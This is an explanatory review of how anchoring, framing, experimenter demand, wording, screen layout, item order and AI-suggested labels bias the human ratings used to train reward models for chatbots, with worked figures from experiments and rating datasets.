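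One explanation for anchoring effects is that participants don't always believe the anchors are random. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson in which a third of participants thought their social security digits were informative. Experimenters in Amsterdam made that belief hard to hold by having 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to set their own anchor. They then asked participants whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount and what their lowest price was. The fifth with the highest rolls asked for €6.74 on average and the fifth with the lowest €6.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

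*Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) found in an online test that anchoring was stronger when participants had more information about how the anchor was chosen. This information should have weakened anchoring if people anchor because they believe the number is informative. The explanation may have drawn attention to the number, but whatever the reason, a disclaimer can't be relied on to reduce anchoring.

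Ariely and colleagues found evidence against the information theory. They played 44 students three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, and before each pricing question asked whether they would accept 10, 50 or 90 cents. Half the students saw these sums in rising order and half in falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so students who treated them purely as information should have ended up with similar prices. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10. This supports the idea that people stay consistent with their first answer, but it doesn't explain why the first number affected them. They may have taken it for a hint. AI suggestions shown to raters are clearly meant to be informative, so the weak results for dice and random-number generators give little reason to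 expect that these suggestions will also have weak effects.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change an answer without supplying any number to copy. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

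This result has replicated better than the social security experiment. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear effect in the same direction, about half as large as the original.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a pure framing effect, meaning that people respond differently to descriptions they understand to be equivalent. People may read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. If so, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found that it persisted despite attempts to remove the ambiguity.

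This reading is harder to apply to sums of money. In 2006, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues told 20 people that they had received £50 and offered them a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. When the certain outcome was to "keep £20", they gambled 43% of the time, compared with 62% when it was to "lose £30". Losing £30 of £50 leaves exactly £20, so this looks more like pure framing, although the sample was small.

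Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them can carry information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started out full, so a listener can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it. Asking raters which response is less harmful may similarly suggest that both contain some harm. Their labels would then differ from those for "which response is safer?", partly because they had reasonably concluded that the designers wanted them to look for harm.

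### The middle of a price list

In lists of choices such as Holt and Laury's, the middle acts as a cue. People tend to switch from one option to the other near it, perhaps because it feels like a sensible compromise or because they assume the researcher centred the list on a typical answer.

Someone who simply switches halfway through Holt and Laury's ten rows makes five safe choices, which implies a risk-aversion coefficient r between 0.15 and 0.41. If the researcher deletes the first three rows, where almost everyone chooses the safe lottery, the middle of the list becomes the original row 7. Switching there corresponds to six safe choices on the full list, so the same person now appears more risk-averse, with r between 0.41 and 0.68, even though the remaining lotteries are unchanged.

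Jonathan Beauchamp, Daniel Benjamin, David Laibson and Christopher Chabris tested whether 550 people favoured the middle of a list by varying which options appeared there. Their estimates of people's risk preferences shifted with the lists, but became stable when they accounted for this tendency in their statistical model. They could make that correction because they had used several versions of the list. With one fixed list, a researcher can't tell a moderate preference from a tendency to pick the middle row. The random-price mechanism has the same problem with its price range.

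### Do higher stakes help?

Critics of such experiments often say that people would answer correctly if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Every student first worked on one type of problem without a bonus, then on another type with a maximum bonus of either $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment, or $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

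All the problems had correct answers. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Students estimated the chance that a woman with a positive result has the disease. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or about 8%. People usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. An easier version gave the numbers of women and included a diagram.

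| Bias | Task | Change in errors when the top bonus rose from $1.30 to $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of base rates, abstract version | Estimate a probability from percentages | Not significant |
| Neglect of base rates, intuitive version | Estimate the same thing from counts | Not significant, with a slight hint of improvement |
| Anchoring | Estimate a quantity after considering an unrelated number | Not significant |
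| Failure to think through possibilities, abstract version | Choose which cards to turn over to test a rule | Not significant |
| Failure to think through possibilities, intuitive version | Do the same in an everyday setting | Not significant, with a slight hint of improvement |
| Reliance on intuition | Solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Fewer errors, an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations |

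The large bonus made students try harder. They spent about 40% longer on the problems, whereas the normal bonus barely changed their response times compared with no bonus. But depending on the task, they still got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong at the highest stakes, and the experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points. Sixty-eight researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had expected performance to improve by 25% with the normal bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

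Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people check a tempting first answer but doesn't teach them a method they lack. Within each bonus level, students who spent longer on a problem were hardly more likely to solve it. Counting dots, as in Calford and Chakraborty's experiment, is different because anyone who takes the time can get the answer. Paying raters more might therefore help them spot an invented quotation in a long response, but it is less likely to help with an anchor they haven't noticed.

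The evidence on stakes is weaker for prices, which have no correct answer. Ariely and colleagues used payments ten times larger in the experiment with social security digits and long sounds than in an earlier one with short sounds, and anchoring was no weaker. But students still had little incentive to resist the anchor. If a student's true price was midway between the averages of the high-digit and low-digit groups, stating either average would have cost the student about 7 cents per sound under the random-price mechanism.

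In the 53 studies that Li and colleagues combined, the average correlation was 0.31 when nobody was paid according to their answers, 0.24 when only some participants or answers counted, and 0.16 when every participant had at least one decision that counted. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found no clear effect of payment. But only eight studies were in the last group, and the margin of error is wide enough that giving every participant a decision that counts could remove the average anchoring effect or make no difference.

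## How much do people answer as they think the researcher wants?

A demand effect is a change in people's answers caused by their beliefs about what a researcher or employer wants. For example, a rater who looks harder for harm because the question mentions it is acting on a guess about what the designers want. Paying for honest answers may not remove this effect, since a rater may care more about pleasing the researcher than about the few cents at stake.

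### The good subject

The idea owes much to Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School and needed a task that people would refuse to do unless hypnotised. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes his failure to find one. Participants handed over their watches and received 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others worked for hours even though a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they are closer to anecdotes than to measurements.

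Orne also thought that participants want the study to succeed, which is why they ask at the end whether they have ruined it. In his account, they pick up cues from campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure, work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and help to confirm it, mostly without realising. Orne expected subtle cues to have the most influence. He suspected that if the cues were too obvious, people would lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

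Demand effects are easy to confuse with instruction-following and social desirability. A rater who is told to prefer short answers, and does so, is following instructions. If the rater is told only to choose the better answer but favours short ones because the company seems to like them, that is a demand effect. Social desirability is the wish to look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find. It can conflict with demand, as when a participant suspects that an economist wants to show how selfish people are but would rather appear generous.

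### Putting bounds on a hidden influence

Researchers can't observe what people would have said if they hadn't guessed at a study's purpose. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimate a range for those answers by telling some participants what the researcher expects. Suppose people rate a chatbot's response at 48 out of 100 on average. A second group, told that the researcher expects high ratings, averages 55, and a third, told that she expects low ratings, averages 45. The average if no one had guessed should then lie between 45 and 55, so hidden cues may have lowered the original average by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 3.

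This works only if the researcher's message influences people at least as much as the hidden cues do. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant combines the two into a belief that runs from −1 (certain that the researcher wants a low answer) to +1 (certain that she wants a high one). Let c be the probability, in the participant's mind, that the hidden cue reflects the researcher's wishes and isn't just noise, and let m be the same probability for the message. If the cue points to low answers and the message to high ones,

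belief = (m − c) / (1 − m × c)

With c at 0.3 and m at 0.6, the belief is 0.37, so the participant errs on the high side and the group's average is a valid upper bound. With m at 0.2, the belief is −0.11, so people told to expect high ratings still think the researcher wants low ones. Their average could be 55 when the truth is 60, and the interval would not contain the true figure. The researcher could not detect this from the data, because averages of 45, 48 and 55 show only that people's ratings move in the direction of the message.

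De Quidt and colleagues argue that an outright statement is stronger than the hints in a typical study. They checked this against five earlier studies of the dictator game, in which a participant divides money with someone who has no say. Those studies had made participants more or less anonymous, or varied whether a white foreigner was present in a laboratory in Sierra Leone. This changed giving by about 21% on average. De Quidt and colleagues' milder messages changed it by 17% and their stronger ones by 42%, so the milder version may be slightly too weak for some studies.

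Bounds on the difference between two groups are wider than bounds on one group's average, because demand could have affected both groups. Suppose the original question gets an average rating of 48, with bounds of 45 and 55, and a reworded version gets 60, with bounds of 57 and 64. The observed difference is 12 points, but the true difference could be as small as 57 − 55 = 2 or as large as 64 − 45 = 19.

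### Stating an expectation and asking a favour

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. In the weak messages, the researchers told participants that they expected people reading these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. In the strong messages, they told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less of it. The table shows the gap between the "more" and "less" groups, in standard deviations, for participants with real money at stake.

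| What participants decided | Weak message | Strong message |
|---|---|---|
| How much money to take in a week instead of now | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| How much to invest at known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| How much to invest at unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| How hard to work without a bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| How hard to work for a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| How much to lie for money | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| How much to give another person (dictator game) | 0.24 | 0.69 |
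| What split to offer someone who can refuse it | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| What split to insist on when someone else offers | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| How much to entrust to another person | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| How much of the entrusted money to return | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.61 |

In the dictator game, people gave 38% of their dollar when told that the researchers expected more giving, and 32% when told that the researchers expected less. When the researchers asked people to give more or less as a favour, they gave 43% and 25% respectively. Only three of the eleven measured effects of stating an expectation are clearly distinguishable from zero, and de Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in ordinary experiments are probably modest.

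The gap between the two columns is harder to interpret. Both kinds of message had similar effects on what participants believed the researchers hoped to find. But the question recorded only the direction of that belief, so the strong message may still have made people surer of it. The strong message is also a polite request, so part of the response may be the obedience that Orne saw.

Real money made little difference in the dictator game, the investment task and the choice between money now and later. Participants who made hypothetical decisions responded to the messages about as much as those who played for about a dollar. But when participants pressed two keys for ten minutes, strong messages moved effort by 0.78 standard deviations if the work earned no bonus and by only 0.23 if it paid a cent per 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing the researchers motivated people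 about as much as a 20% rise in that rate. They suggest that larger stakes might weaken demand effects elsewhere too, or might make people feel more obliged to help.

Few people went against an obvious request. When 999 participants repeated a task, this time with a strong message about what the researcher wanted, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% gave the same answer and 5% moved the other way. This counts against Orne's suspicion that people tend towards honesty when they can see what the experimenter wants.

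### Did participants notice?

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether knowing a study's hypothesis leads people to confirm it. They repeated five published experiments, with more than 12,000 participants in total. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets. Some read that the researchers expected people to favour outlets friendly to their own party, and others read that the researchers expected the opposite. Stating the hypothesis did not reliably increase the predicted effect in any of the experiments.

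Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, describing a hostile country as a democracy changed support for attacking it by 14 percentage points more with the bonus than without it. The bonus also added about 5 points to the effect of describing a welfare recipient as lazy instead of unlucky, though this result was borderline. It had no detectable effect among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

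Many participants may not have noticed what the researchers wanted. Across the studies, a third of those who received no hint could pick the hypothesis from a list afterwards. In the first two surveys, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. Sood, quoted in the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), attributes the lack of demand effects to this inattention. De Quidt and colleagues' data give this explanation some support. About 65% of their nationally representative panel failed an attention check, and those who passed responded significantly more to the messages. Since employers want raters who read closely, the survey results may understate how much raters respond.

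Laboratory students were also hard to influence, though they should be more attentive. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) examined whether a dishonest researcher could use strong messages to make a well-known result disappear. They tested 236 students and almost 1,500 people online. One task used the random-price mechanism to find what people would pay for lotteries with a $10 prize. People usually overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Students asked to go low on a 10% chance still valued it at $1.74 on average, well above its expected value of $1, and those asked to go high on a 90% chance valued it at $6.11, well below its expected value of $9.

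The messages moved answers by roughly 0.1 standard deviations in each direction online, and by no more than that among the students. The gap between the "higher" and "lower" groups was about a third of the one de Quidt and colleagues had found with strong messages. Differences in the participants, quality control or wording could explain this. Winichakul and colleagues asked for "a higher action" in every task, which is a vague way to ask someone to name a higher price. Their messages never reversed an established result, but in the online samples, sending opposite messages to the two groups in a comparison created an effect where none should exist. Small shifts matter most when the true difference is close to zero, as it is for two responses of similar quality.

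Other recent work also reassures experimenters. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports on 2,254 people who received explicit cues in a dictator game and two other common designs. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

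A World Bank blog post questions how far such results extend beyond one-off online studies. The stakes in those studies were trivial, participants never met the researchers, and their answers couldn't affect any future benefit. People in a development programme may have received life-changing sums and may hope for more. In an evaluation of support for small businesses, the post's author found that firms in the programme had overstated their employment to the government.

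### When the researcher is the employer

Raters are more like those firms than like a survey participant who leaves after ten minutes. They may depend on the employer for next month's work, and the employer writes their guidelines and decides which labels to reject. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection can cost a worker more than the payment for one task, because many employers accept only workers with high approval rates. De Quidt and colleagues required a rate above 95%. Mummolo and Peterson expected this pressure to make workers especially eager to please, but found no effect from stating a hypothesis. However, neither team threatened to reject work because of the answers people gave. Rejecting labels that disagree with the designers' is closer to offering the 25-cent bonus, which did change some answers.

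If labels responded as the decisions in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments did, a weak hint about what the designers expect would do little damage. Suppose raters like two responses, A and B, equally, their opinions follow a bell curve, and telling them that the designers expect A to win influences them as much as telling them the same about B. Weak messages would then put A's share of the labels at about 47% or 53%, depending on which response they favoured, and strong messages would put it at about 38% or 62%. A reward model trained on labels given after strong messages would learn a reward gap of about 0.5 in favour of whichever response the employer seemed to prefer, although neither was better.

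Employers can also get agreement by choosing who does the work. InstructGPT's developers wrote the labelling instructions in 2022 and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to Coyne, the developers compared applicants' rankings with their own, graded applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts, and could screen out people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That year, Anthropic instead chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their written conversations with the model, didn't filter them by agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

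Screening raters can skew labels even if no rater tries to please the researcher. Suppose 60% of applicants share the designers' taste for warm answers and match the designers' labels 85% of the time, while the other 40% prefer blunt answers and match them 65% of the time. Applicants must match at least 15 of 20 labels to pass a test. About 93% of the first group pass, compared with 25% of the second, so 85% of the raters who pass prefer warm answers. On pairs where the two groups disagree, the learned reward gap grows from 0.4 without the test to 1.7 with it. Such a test is still useful because it would reject about 98% of people who answered at random.

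Whether this tendency is a problem depends on the rater's job. If raters are hired to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, the employer wants them to conform. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on pay: workers in real jobs also respond to what they think the boss wants, so a researcher may want to measure that response too. Raters may still guess wrong, for instance by rewarding long answers that the designers never asked for, and the obvious remedy is clearer guidelines.

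The same deference is a bias when raters are supposed to give independent evidence or speak for the public. Coyne argues that designers contradict themselves if they give raters independent authority but also select them for agreement, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they differ. Designers who do these things and then credit the public with the result appear to hand over responsibility that they have kept.

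Without any checks, a project could mistake careless labels for dissenting ones. Even Anthropic banned a few raters for very poor work. A project that wants the public's views could test applicants only on items where reasonable people wouldn't disagree, such as whether a response answers the question at all. That would catch most people who click at random while keeping those who prefer a blunt answer.

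## How do wording, scale and order change the labels given to model outputs?

Changing the question, the scale or the screen can change a rater's label, even when the rater isn't trying to please anyone. Researchers have tested this by giving similar groups of raters the same items in different forms. Few of these experiments use chatbot responses, and most use tweets, photographs or routes through a game, so they are better evidence that such effects exist than of their size in reward modelling.

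### Changing the question while values stay fixed

Researchers usually don't know what raters value, so it is hard to tell whether a new wording changed raters' values or only their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching raters what to value. Raters learned the rules of a driving game, in which players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 per coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal, and then compared pairs of short routes.

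Even with fixed values, a rater could take "better" to mean a higher score so far or better decisions. Suppose the goal is 10 moves away. Route A makes three moves in the wrong direction but picks up a coin, for a score of −2. Route B makes three moves towards the goal, for a score of −3. Route A leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, while Route B leaves it 7 moves away. A driver who continues perfectly will finish with 35 points after A and 40 after B. A rater judging the score so far should therefore pick A, and one judging the decisions should pick B.

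Software that learns rewards from labels has to assume that raters use one of these standards, and most of it assumes they judge by the score so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters follow whichever standard the software assumed. They then checked whether a computer player using a reward learned from these raters' labels played almost perfectly more often than one using a reward learned from an untreated group's labels.

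| Change to the task | Raters in treated and untreated groups | Labels moved towards the intended standard? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's score so far | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show how many points each route's mistakes cost | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters to judge the score so far | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
| Train raters to judge decisions | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
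| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Ask which path "reflects better decision-making" | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the numbers worked, but a real project couldn't do this because it would need to know the reward before collecting the labels. Training raters is more practical but tiring. When raters trained on the driving game and then labelled routes in a different game, those who had learned to judge scores kept doing so. The training had no detectable effect on those who had learned to judge decisions, and they also reported more trouble concentrating.

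Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but the evidence for its effect comes from nine people per group. The significance tests also compare individual labels, and one person's labels aren't independent. The wording didn't always have the effect the designers intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make raters think about where each route left the vehicle. The question significantly moved labels towards judging decisions instead.

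Most of these rewordings aren't framing effects in the strict sense, because they change the meaning of the question. A rater who picks A when asked about immediate outcomes and B when asked about decisions has answered both questions honestly. A question such as "Which do you prefer?" leaves each rater to choose a standard, which the software must then infer.

### Features and verdicts

Questions that seem logically equivalent can also produce different labels. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals. Some raters saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others only said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Each rule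 had 2,000 items, and 20 raters labelled each item under each method.

The feature questions produced more violations for all four rules, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference persisted when raters answering the feature questions knew what kind of setting the items were for. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, so positive or negative wording does not explain the result.

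Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could harm someone. Part of the gap could also come from careless answers. A rater who wrongly says "yes" 5% of the time has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on one question about a violation, but a 14% chance of raising at least one across three independent questions about features. The benefit of the doubt better explains why labels usually differed most often on contentious items. For school meals, 63% of these items received significantly different labels under the two methods.

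Models trained on the feature labels also applied the stricter standard, wrongly flagging more items than models trained on direct verdicts. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels. Coyne's proposal to split "which response is better?" into separate qualities could have a similar problem. If a developer asks raters about tone, accuracy and danger separately, then combines the answers with a formula, the result may be a verdict that the same raters would have rejected.

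### Scores and comparisons

People often choose one bet but put a higher price on another, and labels for chatbot responses show a similar pattern. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. They then checked whether people chose the response with the higher score.

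The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency problem affecting about 60% of comparisons. But in most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs.

Some disagreement would have appeared even with the same method. Bansal and colleagues found 63% agreement between one person's choices and the majority choice of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring also gives 63% agreement between choices and scores. This rough check suggests that switching from choices to scores caused about as much disagreement as switching to another rater.

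Human evaluations of finished systems provide better evidence that the method matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human ones. A small chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 553 instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it ranked highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the chatbot's win rate.

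| Labels used to train the reward model | Gain when people chose between answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices looks about twice as good as training on scores when evaluators also make choices, but slightly worse when they give scores. The standard error of the difference in the first column is roughly 3 points, so chance could explain part of this pattern. However, the pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of question may therefore overestimate how much a model has improved.

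The raters' explanations suggest that people notice different qualities when choosing between responses than when scoring them individually. In one pair, people choosing between the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People scoring them individually marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

### Screens and sequences

Layout can change labels even when the questions and definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout.

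| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

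Raters applied each label least often when both questions appeared on one screen, possibly because they stopped looking once they had found one suitable box. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

Swapping the two screens changed the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 percentage points. In a smaller experiment that Jacob Beck and others published in 2022, the same swap changed it by more than 7 points, from 46.6% to 39.3%. The size of this order effect is therefore uncertain.

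Kern and colleagues then trained a separate small language model on the labels from each layout and tested each model on labels from all five. Average accuracy on offensive language ranged from 77% to 80% and was lowest for the one-screen layout. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The layouts clearly changed how often raters ticked a box, but there is little sign that models trained on different layouts learned different standards of offensiveness.

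Earlier items can also affect the labels given to later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed that, after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective and they gave it a lower score. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Since each rater saw the texts in a different random order, such effects would make raters disagree without consistently favouring any text. Showing everyone the same order would remove this disagreement, but the scores would still be distorted.

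The order of responses within a pair can affect AI raters too. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the order changed which response it chose.

### When an AI answers first

To save time, a developer can have an AI suggest a label and ask a rater to check it. Kern and colleagues warned in 2023 that raters might rely too heavily on such suggestions, but their experiment didn't test this. Li and colleagues' research on anchoring supports the concern. They found stronger effects when the anchor had some relevance to the item, as an AI's suggested label does by design.

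Suppose 60% of raters would choose response A on their own. The AI suggests A, and 30% of raters accept the suggestion without forming a view. A's share rises to 72%, and the learned reward gap more than doubles, from 0.41 to 0.94. The chance that two raters agree also rises, from 52% to 60%, so the labels would look more reliable on a standard quality check.

Following the AI's suggestion can improve a label, for example when the AI has found an invented quotation that the rater missed. But if the rater is supposed to report a personal taste or represent the public, the suggestion replaces the information that the developer is paying for.

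An experiment could separate the AI's influence from its accuracy by suggesting A to a random half of the raters and B to the other half. In the example above, 72% of the first group and 42% of the second would choose A. The 30-point gap is the share of raters who simply follow the AI. Comparing assisted labels with the AI's own labels couldn't measure that share, because people also agree with an AI when it is right.

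### Four kinds of answer and how to tell them apart

All of these experiments compare groups. To find out whether an individual rater has a stable view, researchers need that person to judge the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should do this before deciding how to combine labels, because some labels may not reflect any preference. They divide answers into four types.

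| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Very different scores for the same item, with little in it to have an opinion about | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed from whatever stands out | Different scores for equivalent content, where several standards could apply | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
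| Measurement failure | Confusion or careless reading | A score that makes no sense, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps still unsettled | Similar answers across repeats and wordings | Use it for training |

One rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

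Of four proposed tests, the first repeats an item after a delay to look for non-attitudes, and the second rewords an item without changing its meaning to look for constructed preferences. The third shows the same two responses in the opposite order to identify raters who take shortcuts. The fourth uses several items about the same value, such as privacy, to see whether a rater takes a coherent position.

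None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the designers intended. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, both can pass every test. Detecting such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because a rater with a weak preference will often contradict their own earlier label. A rater who chooses A 73% of the time will repeat their label only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin, so telling the two apart takes many repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference can be worth learning from, but say that developers should distinguish it from answers that reflect no preference and from changes caused by wording or order.

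### How often did raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request. They found similar items using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a rater as inconsistent if the rater scored two similar items at least 15 points apart.

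| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages are weak evidence of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the researchers matched items by the similarity of their prompts, so the responses in a pair could differ. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same prompt 40 has not contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and requiring the same AI model as well left the 44 cases that the researchers classified by hand.

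A robustness check raises further doubts about the measure. In a much larger set of PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, 54.0% at a much looser one, and 54.8% for prompts with the highest possible similarity. If the measure captured self-contradiction, the rate should fall as the items become more alike. It probably stays flat because the scores mostly reflect differences between the responses, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat the stability as reassuring.

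The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people and only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. The other three are a better test of wording, because both requests in each pair ask for the same thing in different words or for information the researchers considered equally harmless. Across these three pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

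| Requests | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

One person scored the two reactor requests at 100 and 0. The average also fell by 15 points with the second wording, so wording probably affected this pair. But for the app, the two averages were almost the same, even though many people changed their scores a lot. Either the wordings pushed different people in opposite directions, or people's scores were unstable. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same wording twice, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

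The four pairs in which one request should count as more harmful give clearer evidence of mistakes. In 7.9% of these ratings, the person scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave a mild description of animal cruelty 100 and a more graphic one 6, perhaps after misreading the scale. But a single researcher decided which request was worse and which pairs were equivalent, and other people might disagree.

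Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of equivalent requests. The average score changed by 17.7 points between wordings, and the change was significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because two people would have to change their scores enormously to produce such a large average, so the survey adds little evidence that wording affects scores.

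### Does dropping inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variation in the person's scores by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in general.

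This measure can penalise careful judgement. Suppose two raters score five requests about violence, ranging from a history question to a plan for an attack, and each rater's scores have an overall variance of 1,600.

| Rater | Scores for the five requests | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every mention of violence as harmful | 95, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 6 | Below 0.01 |
| Distinguishes between the requests | 10, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 976 | 0.61 |

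The second rater looks far less consistent, but only because they can tell a history question from a plan for an attack.

The measure might also explain another finding. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and raters' ratios correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. But raters who give almost everything in a theme a score near 100 will have both a high average and a low ratio, so the correlation could arise even if all the raters' judgement were equally good.

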